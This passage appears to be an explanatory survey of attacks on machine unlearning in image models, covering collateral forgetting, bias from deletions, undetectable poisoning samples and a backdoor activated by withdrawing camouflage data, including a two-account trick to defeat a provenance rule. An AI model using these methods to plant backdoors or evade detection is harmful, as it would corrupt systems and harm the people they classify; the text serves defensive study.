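In *ROKA*, Shin, Tapia and colleagues (2026) found that approximate unlearning can also damage what a model knows about related subjects. When they made an image model forget cats, its accuracy on dogs fell by almost 60%. An attacker could exploit this by asking a face-recognition company to forget one person so that its system confuses two others. Their remedy strengthens related knowledge while removing the unwanted part, and they report that it preserves accuracy on the remaining data.

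Deletions can do harm even when nobody has chosen them carefully. In *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues randomly removed people from the smaller of two racial groups in a data set, and the model then treated the groups more unequally.

Inspecting samples when they arrive is a poor defence against these attacks, since the labels are correct and the pictures look normal. Automatic detectors may miss them too. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) tested several detectors on harmless but unusually informative samples that an attacker could use against unlearning, and none of those that passively screen data found them.

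The administrator should at least test the model again after deletions. If she measured accuracy separately for each class, she would notice that the model had become worse at recognising dogs. She would probably not find a backdoor, because she doesn't know the trigger.

The administrator could instead adopt a rule that anyone who withdraws some of their data loses all of it. Withdrawing the camouflage would then also remove the polluted aeroplane pictures from the training set, so Liu and colleagues' attacker could no longer choose which pictures to keep. To apply the rule, she would need accurate records of who supplied each sample, but she would not have to judge the samples themselves. But an attacker with two accounts could submit the aeroplanes from one and the camouflage from the other, then withdraw only the camouflage.
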